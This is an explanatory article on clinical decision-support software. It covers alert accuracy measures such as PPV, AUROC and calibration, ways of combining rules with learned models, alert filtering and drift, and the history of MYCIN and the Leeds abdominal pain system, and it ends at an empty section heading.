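# Clinical decision-support systems in medicine: rules, learned models, and the gap between accuracy and patient outcomes

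## What a clinical decision-support system is and how its accuracy is measured

A clinical decision-support system (CDSS) is software that turns data about one patient into an alert, a score or a recommendation for the clinician treating that patient. For example, it might warn that a new prescription interacts with a drug the patient already takes, or estimate the chance that someone on an ordinary ward will soon need intensive care. The clinician still makes the decision. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* dates the first computer-based systems to the 1970s, when they were time-consuming to use, poorly connected to other hospital software and often confined to academic research. Many systems now run inside the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital or clinic software that holds patient data.

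People also use the term more loosely. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, notes that it can cover documentation templates and reference material, which involve no inference about a particular patient. The guidance also explains which decision software is excluded from regulation as a medical device. To be excluded, software must work from medical information, must not analyse images or physiological signals, and must give its recommendations to a health professional. It must also let that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. A program that analyses CT scans is therefore a device under US law.

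### One alert from start to finish

A man is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. At six in the morning, a nurse measures his pulse, blood pressure and breathing rate and enters them into the EHR, which already holds the night's blood results. The software combines these values into a score, which is the inference step. The score has passed a threshold the hospital set in advance, so the software sends an alert to the bedside nurse, a doctor's phone or a team in another building. A doctor who takes the alert seriously examines him, finds an infection in his abdomen and starts antibiotics. However, doctors who have already dismissed several false alerts that night may dismiss this one too, which is usually called alert fatigue. Antibiotics may save him, but they may also fail, or he might have recovered without them.

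Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, describe this kind of monitoring as a process of collecting data, interpreting them, communicating the risk and responding, rather than as a single diagnostic test. Two hospitals could run identical software and get different results if their messages go to different people.

The Advance Alert Monitor, which the American health group Kaiser Permanente uses to spot ward patients who are getting worse, shows how much design can go into the steps after a prediction. At the threshold Kaiser chose, the software raised only 2.8 alerts per 100 patients per day, according to *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*. Specially trained nurses then reviewed the flagged patients remotely. Kaiser Permanente (2020) says this screening spares bedside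 staff unnecessary interruptions, and credits the better outcomes it reports to workflow and teamwork as well as software. Kaiser is describing its own programme, but its explanation for the outcomes is plausible.

### Predefined rules and learned models

The inference step can use a predefined rule, an if-then statement written by people, such as "If creatinine has risen by half, alert" (creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail). NEWS2, the early warning score that hospitals across NHS England use for adult patients, is a longer rule based on vital signs that experts chose. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* points out that NEWS2 does not include age, frailty or laboratory results, and that it produces many false positives.

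A learned model is a formula or network whose parameters its developers fitted to past patient data. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used the records of 5,909 patients to estimate how much weight each finding should get, rather than choosing the weights themselves.

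Knowledge-based and data-driven systems can be hard to tell apart. *Uptake of Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Professionals* (Exmann, Hiltunen and colleagues, 2026) classifies CHA2DS2-VASc as data-driven rather than knowledge-based, although it is a simple points score for stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. Many systems also combine rules with learned models.

### How many hospitals use them

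Predictive models are now common in US hospitals. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed answers from 2,203 acute-care hospitals to a national survey that ran from April to October 2025. After weighting the answers to represent the whole country, they found that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI and 57% used it inside the EHR. The survey's definition of predictive AI included older statistical scores as well as machine learning. On a separate question about particular uses, 70% of hospitals reported predicting the course or risks of inpatients, and 54% reported using AI for clinical decision support.

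The figure for predictive AI inside the EHR was 71% in 2024. The steep drop in 2025 is probably due to a change in counting. The 2024 count left out hospitals that answered "don't know", while the 2025 count treats them as non-users.

A hospital may report using a model that few of its staff consult. Exmann and colleagues instead surveyed 151 individual professionals, mostly doctors and nurses, who care for older people in six European countries and the United States. About half had used a CDSS at work, and 22% had used a predictive one. Use of any CDSS ranged from 3 of 20 respondents in Italy to 18 of 20 in Finland. The study's local leaders chose the participants, so these are not national rates.

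### Sensitivity, specificity and the share of alerts that are true

Suppose a CDSS monitors 1,000 patients, 30 of whom have the condition it is designed to detect. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags. At a sensitivity of 80%, it flags 24 of the 30 and misses 6. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. At a specificity of 90%, it correctly passes over 873 of the other 970 and wrongly flags 97. The staff receive 121 alerts in total. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, is 24/121, or about 20%.

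So a system that is right about 80% of the sick and 90% of the well is wrong in four alerts out of five. Ten per cent of a big group simply outnumbers eighty per cent of a small one. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, give the general formula, in which prevalence is the share of monitored patients who have the condition:

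$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

They also recommend reporting the number needed to evaluate, which is 1 divided by the PPV. In the example it is five, so a doctor examines five flagged patients to find one who has the condition.

Now keep the same 30 patients and the same software, and change only how many other people it monitors.

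| Patients monitored | With the condition | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 24 | 7 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 24 | 97 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 24 | 997 | 2% |

Romero-Brufau and colleagues describe an 18-year-old blood donor whose HIV test was repeatedly reactive. The test caught almost every infection and had a specificity of 99.5%, but only about 2 in 10,000 young women like her carried the virus at the time, so her chance of infection was around 4%. The same problem is less severe on hospital wards, where serious deterioration happens about twice per 100 patient-days. At that rate, with sensitivity at 99%, lowering specificity from 99% to 96% cuts the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) from about two thirds to one third.

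Van Calster and colleagues explain that the PPV matters more at the bedside because sensitivity and specificity describe how the system performs on patients whose diagnosis is already known. A clinician reading an alert does not have a diagnosis yet and needs to know how often such alerts are correct.

### AUROC and calibration

All three of those measures depend on where the hospital sets the threshold. Developers most often advertise the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called the C-statistic), which does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

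Suppose two patients with the condition score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The sick patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one sick and one well patient (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Adding three hundred more well patients with the same spread of scores leaves the AUROC at 0.83, because each comparison still takes one patient from each group. But the PPV would fall sharply at any threshold that flags some of the well patients. In practice, the AUROC can also differ at a hospital where the condition is rarer, because that hospital may also have a different mix of patients.

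A model can therefore have a respectable AUROC and a very low PPV. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected independent tests of the models that Epic, a leading EHR company, supplies to its customers. One study, at Yale New Haven hospitals, found that Epic's index of patient deterioration had an AUROC of 0.80, a figure that does not depend on the alert threshold. At one threshold the index had a sensitivity of 50%, a specificity of 91% and a PPV of 6%, or roughly one true alert in seventeen. At a higher threshold the PPV rose to 14%, but the index caught only 24% of the patients who deteriorated.

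Choosing by AUROC can even lead a hospital to buy the wrong system. Romero-Brufau and colleagues compare two illustrative warning scores with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.88. At a workable threshold, the first catches 85% of deteriorations but produces 16 alerts a day per 100 patients, about one in nine of them true. The second catches 70% with 6 alerts a day, about one in three of them true, so many wards would be better off with it.

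Specialists disagree about whether the AUROC is misleading. Romero-Brufau and colleagues say it is misleading for rare events and that hospitals should not use it to choose a warning score. Van Calster and colleagues disagree, because it measures ranking, which is all it was meant to measure. The two groups differ little in practice, since Van Calster and colleagues also hold that no AUROC value is high enough to make a model "useful".

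AUROC also doesn't measure whether the probabilities are right. Dividing every probability ADNEX produces by 100 would leave the order of the patients and the AUROC unchanged, but a woman almost certain to have cancer would get a risk below 1% and advice against extensive surgery. The model would no longer be calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks would not match how often the event occurs. In a calibrated model, about 10% of the patients given a 10% risk have the event.

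ADNEX ranked women well but understated their risk in its external validation, a test of the finished model on patients from places or periods not used to build it. The validation covered 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. The AUROC was 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than the model's probabilities implied.

Whether that error matters depends on the threshold, and choosing a threshold is a medical judgement about which mistake is worse. Doctors often use 10% for ADNEX, which amounts to accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each cancer that gets the right one. At that threshold the model flagged 578 women. Of these, 414 had cancer and 164 did not, and it missed 20 cancers. Van Calster and colleagues weigh the two kinds of error with a measure called net benefit, which here counts each false positive as one ninth of a true positive:

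$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{414}{894} - \frac{1}{9} \times \frac{164}{894} \approx 0.44$$

Extensive surgery for all 894 women, with no model, scores 0.43 on the same formula. The model scored higher than operating extensively on everyone or on no one at every threshold that doctors thought reasonable, from 5% to 40%. At 10%, though, a model with an AUROC of 0.91 was only slightly better than extensive surgery for everyone, because nearly half of these women had cancer and the threshold already favoured operating.

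### From accuracy to patients

Offline accuracy is how well a system's outputs match known answers. Every number above measures it, and a researcher can compute them all from stored records without any clinician having seen an alert. A process outcome is a change in what clinicians do. Patel and colleagues mention earlier antibiotics and fluids after sepsis alerts, and closer monitoring after deterioration scores. They also list what false alerts can cause, including needless tests and antibiotics and avoidable transfers to intensive care. A patient outcome is a change in what happens to patients, such as death, stroke or disability. For the man on the surgical ward, the six o'clock score falls under offline accuracy, the antibiotics are a process outcome and his survival is a patient outcome.

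Evidence at one level is not enough to draw conclusions about the next. Romero-Brufau and colleagues again use HIV as a comparison, noting that measuring a blood test's accuracy is different from finding out whether testing blood reduces infections. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) showed that models can keep strong discrimination or calibration after deployment and still leave patients worse off.

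Randomized trials have not yet shown whether offline accuracy leads to better patient outcomes in general monitoring outside intensive care. Yin and colleagues pooled the eligible trials and estimated the odds of death compared with standard care, with an odds ratio below 1 meaning fewer deaths. The odds ratio was 0.91 for rule-based systems, with a plausible range from 0.35 to 2.30, and 1.22 for systems built on predictive models, with a range from 0.61 to 2.31. Both ranges include a large benefit and a doubling of the odds of death, and Yin and colleagues rate their confidence in all these comparisons as very low.

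## How predefined rules and learned models are joined

A hybrid system is a CDSS that uses both predefined rules and learned models. Even a learned risk score becomes part of a hybrid once a hospital adds a predefined rule such as "If the score passes 0.6, page the rapid response nurse". Both approaches go back to the 1970s, when MYCIN used rules weighted with certainty factors and the Leeds abdominal pain system calculated the probability of each diagnosis from past cases.

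### The parts of a system

*A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks prescriptions for anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. Every hour, the software collects new prescriptions from the EHR, along with data such as the patient's age, weight, diagnoses and blood results. Its knowledge base holds 44 rules about patient factors such as kidney function, and 1,129 rules about drugs that interact dangerously with anticoagulants. A learned model, fitted mainly to 75,200 prescriptions from 2020, estimates the probability that a pharmacist will need to intervene.

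The inference engine applies the rules and the model to each prescription. Flagged prescriptions appear on a web dashboard, where hospital pharmacists see the patient's details and the reason for the alert. The software logs whether the rules or the model raised each alert.

A January 2026 review, *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, describes ways to deliver a result besides a dashboard: pop-ups that users must acknowledge, scores shown in the record without an alert, direct links to a set of recommended orders, and messages to a team. Pop-ups were the most common. They are hard to miss, but they interrupt people constantly if the threshold is too low. Staff can easily overlook a score shown without an alert.

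### Sharing rules and calling outside software

HL7, a standards body for health data, publishes *Arden Syntax*, a language for writing medical rules. Each rule is a "medical logic module" that holds enough knowledge for one decision. In a module that sends an alert when creatinine has risen by half, the "evoke" slot names the event that starts the rule, here a new blood result. The "data" slot lists the values to fetch, the "logic" slot compares them, and the "action" slot sends the message. Other slots record the author, the version and the supporting citations.

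The first version of the Arden Syntax standard appeared in April 1992, according to HL7's *The Arden Syntax for Medical Logic Systems* (2011). It had no common way to fetch patient data, so each hospital put its own database references between curly braces, and any hospital that borrowed a rule had to rewrite them. Medexter's *Arden Syntax is part of a comparison of CDS standards* attributes the language's limited adoption to this "curly braces problem". The Australian Digital Health Agency's *HL7 Arden Syntax for Medical Logic Systems, Edition 3.0* describes the main change in the newest edition as support for FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a shared format for items such as a blood result or a prescription.

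The rule or model can also sit on an outside server that the EHR calls through HL7's *CDS Hooks*. A "hook" is a moment in the clinician's work, such as opening a chart or signing an order. When a doctor signs a prescription, the EHR sends the outside service the order and any FHIR data the service has specified in advance. The service should respond in about half a second. It returns "cards", each with a one-sentence summary and labeled info, warning or critical. A card can also include a changed order for the doctor to accept, or a list of reasons for dismissing the advice.

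The EHR can then report whether the doctor accepted or dismissed the card, but it reports nothing if the doctor ignores it. The EHR also does not have to display the card, so the outside service cannot distinguish an ignored warning from one that nobody saw.

US regulators now certify EHR software that can make these calls, under *§170.315(j)(20) Workflow triggers for decision support interventions* (2025). A product can meet the government's base definition of an EHR without meeting this criterion.

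### Five ways of joining them

| Arrangement | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score with a fixed threshold and a response protocol | Vital signs, blood results, history | A set response when the score passes the threshold | Too many false alerts, or a threshold that suits a different hospital |
| Learned reader that feeds guideline rules | A scan or clinical notes | A finding, then the treatment the guideline gives for it | The right treatment for a misread finding |
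| Learned filter on rule-based alerts | The alert, the patient, past responses to similar alerts | A decision to show or suppress the alert | Suppressing an alert that mattered |
| Rules that check a learned recommendation | The recommendation, allergies, kidney function, other drugs | The recommendation, approved, changed or blocked | A wrong entry in the record, or a danger nobody wrote a rule for |
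| Language model with guidelines | Clinical notes and guideline text | Written advice sorted by severity | Fluent advice that misapplies the guideline, or the wrong severity level |

**Score and threshold.** Most warning scores, including Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor, trigger an alert when a model's score crosses a threshold. The same design can discourage unnecessary care. *SmartAlert* (Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts when a repeat blood count will show nothing new, and uses that prediction to trigger an alert in the EHR. In a randomized pilot across 9,270 admissions at two hospitals, patients had an average of 1.54 blood counts in the 52 hours after an alert, 15% fewer than the 1.82 in the comparison group, with no harm on the study's safety measures. The researchers had to agree with clinicians on what model behaviour was acceptable, a judgement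 that more data would not have settled.

**Reader and guideline.** The stroke system in China and the pneumonia system in Utah (both covered in later sections) use this design. An older example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which used language processing to read patient information and then ranked treatments from a knowledge base curated by specialists. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, found 26 studies of Watson, in which its agreement with doctors ranged from 23% to 96%. Agreement was generally lower where hospitals had limited access to the recommended treatments, so in some cases of disagreement the software may have read the notes correctly but recommended a drug the hospital could not supply.

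The Korean anticoagulant system uses rules as a check on its model. Any prescription that breaks a rule gets a risk of 1, whatever the model estimated, and all others keep the model's probability. The rules can therefore only raise the estimated risk. On two days in 2024, the software raised 88 alerts on 466 prescriptions at the hospital where Jeong and colleagues built it. It caught all 12 cases in which pharmacists needed to intervene, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 74%.

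Setting the risk to 1 when a rule fires is also a crude way to combine rules with a learned model. In one validation period at another hospital, rules accounted for 108 of 117 alerts, but only 22 of the 117 needed an intervention. At least 86 of the 108 rule-based alerts therefore needed none, even though their risk was scored as certain. Because all 108 had the same score, a pharmacist couldn't use it to decide which to read first.

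Developers can give a language model a guideline as text instead of coding it rule by rule. *Retrieval-augmented clinical decision support for structured hip-joint disease assessment*, from July 2026, describes software that searches a collection of orthopaedic knowledge for passages relevant to the case and passes them to a language model. A doctor then reviews the model's answer. AI Consult, which clinicians in Kenya use in primary care, adds severity levels. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that an expert panel rated 42 of 1,000 outputs behind its red alerts as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. A language model may overlook a passage it was given, whereas a coded rule gives the same answer every time it receives the same data.

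### Measured results for alert filters

Alert filters exist because clinicians override most drug alerts, as many as 96% in some studies. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies that tried to improve such alerts with learned models. In the studies that counted alerts, the number fell by 14% to 90%. The largest drop was at a Korean hospital, where linking a neural network to the existing rules for children's outpatient prescriptions cut alerts from 1,613 a month to 158. Only two of the ten systems were in use, and nobody had tested any of them at an outside hospital.

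One of those studies used 3.5 million medication alerts from 2019 at a US university hospital to predict which ones clinicians would accept. With the filter set to keep at least 99% of the accepted alerts, the best model could remove 54% of all alerts. Clinicians had accepted 19% of the alerts that remained. These figures imply an acceptance rate of about 9% before filtering, so the filter would roughly double it. But the filter could also remove up to 1% of the accepted alerts, or about 3,000 a year at that hospital, and the study's figures do not show how many of those would have prevented harm.

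The 99% figure also covers only alerts that clinicians accepted. If a tired doctor wrongly dismisses a correct warning, the filter learns to treat such warnings as unwanted and may hide the next one from a doctor who would have acted on it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, published in January 2026, raises this objection to learning from users' responses and adds that developers often train on data from a single organization.

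Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024) describes how a team there trained a model to predict dismissals, then turned its predictions into readable rules about when users are less likely to accept an alert. One rule concerned hospice patients. Because the rule is readable, a committee can discuss whether a particular warning makes sense for someone in a hospice, and keep the warning if it does. This is probably a safer use of dismissal data than letting a model suppress alerts directly.

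*Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity*, an April 2026 study of live use, followed 445 patients with implanted heart monitors before and after their hospitals switched on a filter. The alerts that staff had to review fell by 41%, from 4,261 to 2,509, but the filter caused only part of that drop. The number of potential alerts had already fallen by about 17%, to 3,516, for some other reason, and the filter suppressed 1,007 of those, or 29%.

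MedGuard replaces broad rule-based alerts with learned ones instead of filtering them. In *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, from May 2025, it raised alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and clinicians accepted 57% of them, a far higher rate than is usual for drug alerts. But accepting an alert could mean adding a missing diagnosis to the record, so some acceptances did not change the prescription. Jeong and colleagues also note that an earlier MedGuard study, with a similar alert rate, did not assess how many high-risk prescriptions the software missed.

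A July 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, concludes that single-site studies have shown that suppressing alerts with learned models is feasible. That is fair for drug alerts. Filters can clearly reduce the number of alerts, but there is much less evidence that the suppressed alerts were safe to remove.

### One patient through a small hybrid

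Suppose a 71-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a cough and shortness of breath. The hospital uses a hybrid system with four parts. The system is made up for this example, and its rules are too crude for real treatment.

1. A learned model takes her chest X-ray and blood results and gives a 0.82 probability of pneumonia. The hospital's threshold is 0.5, so the software continues.
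2. A severity rule gives one point each for being 65 or older, confusion, a breathing rate of 30 or more, and low blood pressure. She is 71 and takes 32 breaths a minute, so she gets two points, which is enough for admission.
3. An antibiotic rule selects co-amoxiclav, which contains a penicillin, for patients admitted with pneumonia.
4. An allergy check finds a severe penicillin reaction in her record. It blocks the co-amoxiclav and proposes levofloxacin, which is not a penicillin.

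The allergy check overrides everything before it. Even a pneumonia probability of 0.99 would not get the penicillin past it.

Now suppose she really has heart failure. Fluid in the lungs can look like pneumonia on an X-ray, and the model again gives 0.82. Her age and breathing rate still add two points. The antibiotic rule still selects the hospital's chosen drug for pneumonia, and the allergy check still prevents a dangerous reaction. She receives an antibiotic she does not need, and her heart failure may go untreated. Testing the rules one by one would not reveal the problem, because all three work correctly.

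The threshold makes this worse because it discards the model's uncertainty. If the model is calibrated, about 18 in every 100 patients who score 0.82 do not have pneumonia. The severity rule receives only the conclusion "pneumonia", not the score, so it treats all 100 alike. It would also treat patients who score 0.51 the same way, though about half of them do not have the disease. A missed case is harder to notice. If the patient has pneumonia but the model gives 0.3, the later rules never run and the doctor gets no message.

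The allergy check can also start from an incorrect record. If a patient's recorded penicillin allergy was really a childhood rash unrelated to the drug, a correct rule will still deny her the hospital's preferred treatment. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a September 2026 review, reports that hospital prescribers override more than 90% of drug-allergy alerts, usually for reasons they consider sound.

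The Korean system has this weakness in practice. The right dose of some newer anticoagulants depends on why the patient takes them, and the software infers the reason from diagnoses and the department that placed the order. For 252 of 284 prescriptions, the inferred reason matched the one pharmacists had documented. For the other 32, the dose rules used a reason that differed from the documented one. Reviewers still judged all 88 alerts from those two days technically correct, because that label mainly meant that the alert had fired as designed.

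### Upkeep, drift and missing data

People can read a rule and correct it. During pilot testing, Jeong and colleagues found that their software sometimes retrieved outdated blood results and miscalculated how long a treatment had lasted. They revised nine rules and added six. Developers have to correct a learned model by measuring its errors and refitting it, because it has no single line to edit. However, *AI in orthodontic treatment planning*, a June 2026 review, found that early rule-based systems in that field were transparent but took intensive work to build and were often hard to extend to new questions.

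An editor can update a rule the same day its guideline changes, if someone notices the change. According to Wu and colleagues, doctors who departed from the advice of Oncoguide, a Dutch system that follows cancer guidelines, occasionally said the reason was an outdated guideline. Gaps in the guidelines were a bigger problem. In one study of Oncoguide in bowel cancer, the guideline had no recommendation for 92% of the cases in which doctors and the software disagreed.

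A learned model has a different difficulty because its training data predate the change. The Korean model was trained mostly on what pharmacists corrected in 2020. If the recommended doses change, it will keep estimating risk by the old standard until there are enough new cases to refit it.

Machine-learning systems keep learning from new data only if someone builds them to do so, although *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* (September 2025) describes them as learning continuously. The Korean model kept the same parameters throughout its validation. A fixed model can become less accurate as patients or record-keeping change, a problem called drift.

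Drift can affect rules too, but the result is often easier to see than with a learned model. If a laboratory switches its creatinine results from milligrams per decilitre to micromoles per litre, the numbers become about 88 times larger. A rule that looks for a rise of half will then fire for nearly everyone, and staff will complain the same day. A learned model can fail less visibly. For example, a hospital might start measuring lactate, a blood marker of severe illness, in every emergency patient, when doctors used to order it only for people who looked very ill. A model that had learned to treat the order itself as a warning sign would now give healthier patients higher scores. Each alert would look plausible on its own, so the problem could last for months.

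Hospitals therefore need to check old alerts as well as new ones. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for this, developed in a large health system. The procedure aims to repair faulty pop-up alerts and keep those that improve care.

Moving a system to another hospital raises similar problems. Jeong and colleagues tested their finished system at two other hospitals without refitting it. The AUROC was 0.92 at the original hospital and 0.87 to 0.88 in the larger tests elsewhere. The share of alerts that pharmacists called useful fell much further, from 86% at the original hospital to 26% at one of the others. But the share that led to an intervention was higher there, at 26% compared with 14% at the original hospital. Pharmacists at that hospital counted the same number of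 alerts as useful and as needing an intervention, so they may have used a stricter definition of "useful".

Missing data affect rules and learned models differently. A rule that needs a kidney result usually cannot fire without one, and unless its author planned for this, the clinician sees no alert and may assume nothing is wrong. The Korean learned model produces a probability even when results are missing. It contributed to 39% of alerts at the hospital with the stricter pharmacists, compared with 26% at the original one, and Jeong and colleagues think missing laboratory results were the likely cause. Some of those alerts may still have been useful, because a patient on anticoagulants who has had no recent blood tests may need one. The pharmacist can act on that only if the alert shows that a result is missing rather than abnormal.

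## MYCIN and the Leeds abdominal pain system

In the early 1970s, researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Around the same time, the surgeon Tim de Dombal and colleagues in England developed the Leeds abdominal pain system, which estimated the likely cause of sudden abdominal pain. MYCIN used rules supplied by specialists, while the Leeds system used counts of how often past patients with each disease had each symptom. Both did well against experienced doctors in early tests. MYCIN never went into routine care, but British hospitals used the Leeds system and diagnosis there improved. Researchers took years to work out how much of the improvement came from the computer.

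### Rules and backward chaining

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter by the developers, describes the Stanford project's original plan for software that, much like a modern prescription alert, would check antibiotic prescriptions and warn about poor choices. It would have needed data from three separate Stanford computers, in the pharmacy, the clinical laboratory and bacteriology. The team also realised that the software would have to be able to choose an antibiotic before it could criticise a doctor's choice. They built a consultation program instead, and the doctor typed in the patient's details, so nobody had to link the three computers.

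MYCIN had several hundred rules about infections and antibiotics. One, paraphrased, was: "If the organism is gram-positive, round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus." Gram-positive bacteria keep the colour of a standard laboratory dye.

MYCIN applied its rules mainly by backward chaining, which starts from a question and works back to the data needed to answer it. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that concluded with an identity, such as the streptococcus rule, and tried to establish each rule's conditions. If another rule could settle a condition, MYCIN turned to that rule. Otherwise it displayed a question for the doctor. Alert rules in today's hospitals usually work in the opposite direction, starting from new data such as a blood result.

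The developers first considered storing medical facts as a network of linked concepts. They chose rules partly because the team's two medical experts, the clinical pharmacologist Stanley Cohen and the infectious-disease physician Stanton Axline, could follow a chain of rules and say where it went wrong. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, coded the rules that Cohen and Axline stated at each meeting and quickly showed them the consequences.

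### Certainty factors

The 0.7 in the streptococcus rule is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true) for how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. Expert physicians estimated these numbers, as *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976) explains. If two rules supported the same conclusion with factors *x* and *y*, MYCIN combined them like this:

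$$\text{CF} = x + y(1 - x)$$

If one rule supports streptococcus with 0.6 and another with 0.4, their combined support is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. The first rule falls 0.4 short of certainty, and the second closes 40% of that gap. The order of the rules makes no difference, and supporting evidence cannot take the total above 1.

Doubt about a condition also weakened the conclusion. If the doctor was 0.8 certain that the organism was round, and sure of the other two conditions, the streptococcus rule contributed 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

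*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports that the team first tried to treat the weights as probabilities but gradually abandoned that reading. A certainty factor of 0.7 for streptococcus measures the support for that organism and does not imply a 30% chance that the organism is something else, as a probability of 70% would. The method was convenient because a specialist could add a rule without data on how common each infection was, and it became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems.

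However, the formula can count the same evidence twice. Suppose a rule about fever contributes 0.6 and a rule about a fast pulse contributes 0.4, but the pulse is fast only because of the fever. The combined 0.76 is too high. Shortliffe and Heckerman later argued, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, that belief networks overcome many of the model's limitations. A belief network is a diagram of which facts influence which others, with probabilities attached, so it can represent the link between fever and pulse.

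### The blinded evaluation of MYCIN

An early test of MYCIN on blood infections was hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the computer and disagreed with each other about the best treatment. In the next test, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues hid the source of each recommendation. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult meningitis cases from the records of a county hospital. The team gave a written summary of each case to MYCIN and to five Stanford infectious-disease faculty members, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. They added the treatment each patient had received, for a total of ten prescriptions per case.

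Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then rated the prescriptions. They read the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, and did not know that one prescriber was a computer program.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 65% |
| Best-rated faculty member | 50 | 62.5% |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 57.5% |
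| Average of the five faculty members | 44.4 | 55.5% |
| Resident | 36 | 45% |
| Medical student | 24 | 30% |

MYCIN got the highest score, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. This is stronger evidence that it was about as good as Stanford's specialists than that it was better. MYCIN, three of the faculty members and the doctors who had treated the patients all covered every treatable organism, but the treating doctors tended to prescribe several drugs where one or none would have been enough.

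MYCIN's winning score was only 65%, mainly because the judges disagreed with each other. MYCIN failed to win a majority in three cases, each time after recommending penicillin alone. In one of them, the judges split four to four over whether to add a second drug before the laboratory had identified the organism. When experts disagree this much, no prescriber can score close to 100%, and a system's measured accuracy depends partly on who judges it.

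The evaluation showed that hand-written rules could match specialists on a narrow, difficult problem. But it tested accuracy only offline, on ten tidy summaries that a person had prepared. Yu and colleagues left open whether doctors would accept the program, how it would affect patients, what it would cost and who would be legally responsible.

MYCIN never got far enough for anyone to answer those questions. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) described it as running only in a research setting. Typing was probably a large part of the problem. In *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, from 1978, the doctor types an answer to each question and uses special key combinations to correct mistakes. Some of those answers were laboratory results already stored on another Stanford computer. Asking the doctor for everything had let the team build a prototype quickly, but it made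 the finished program slow to use on a busy ward. The rules also needed frequent updating, which an ordinary hospital, unlike a research group, probably could not manage.

### Bayes' theorem in Leeds

The Leeds system required much less typing from doctors. A doctor filled in a form about the patient's history and examination, and someone entered the answers into the computer, which printed a probability for each of seven diseases. The most common were appendicitis and "non-specific abdominal pain", meaning pain that goes away without anyone finding a cause.

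The calculation used Bayes' theorem, which updates the probability of a disease as each finding comes in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only those two diseases are possible, and that of 1,000 past patients 400 had appendicitis and 600 had non-specific pain. A new patient has two findings:

- The pain has moved to the lower right of the abdomen. This happened in 70% of the patients with appendicitis and 20% of those with non-specific pain.
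- The abdomen hurts when the doctor suddenly stops pressing on it. This happened in 80% and 30%.

Before any findings, the chance of appendicitis is 40%. The moving pain fits 280 of the appendicitis patients and 120 of the others, so the chance rises to 280/400, or 70%. The second finding fits 80% of the 280, which is 224, and 30% of the 120, which is 36. The chance is now 224/260, or about 86%. In one line:

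$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2 \times 0.3} \approx 0.86$$

Multiplying the percentages assumes that the two findings are independent among patients with the same disease. If they always occurred together, the second would add no information and the right answer would still be 70%. So the Leeds method, like certainty factors, could count the same evidence twice.

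Unlike MYCIN's formula, the Leeds system could take account of how common each disease was. If only 6% of patients had appendicitis, the same two findings would give a probability of 37% instead of 86%. But the Leeds system needed records of many patients with known diagnoses, and its frequencies could be wrong for a hospital with different patients or doctors who examined them differently.

### The first comparison with doctors, and tests elsewhere

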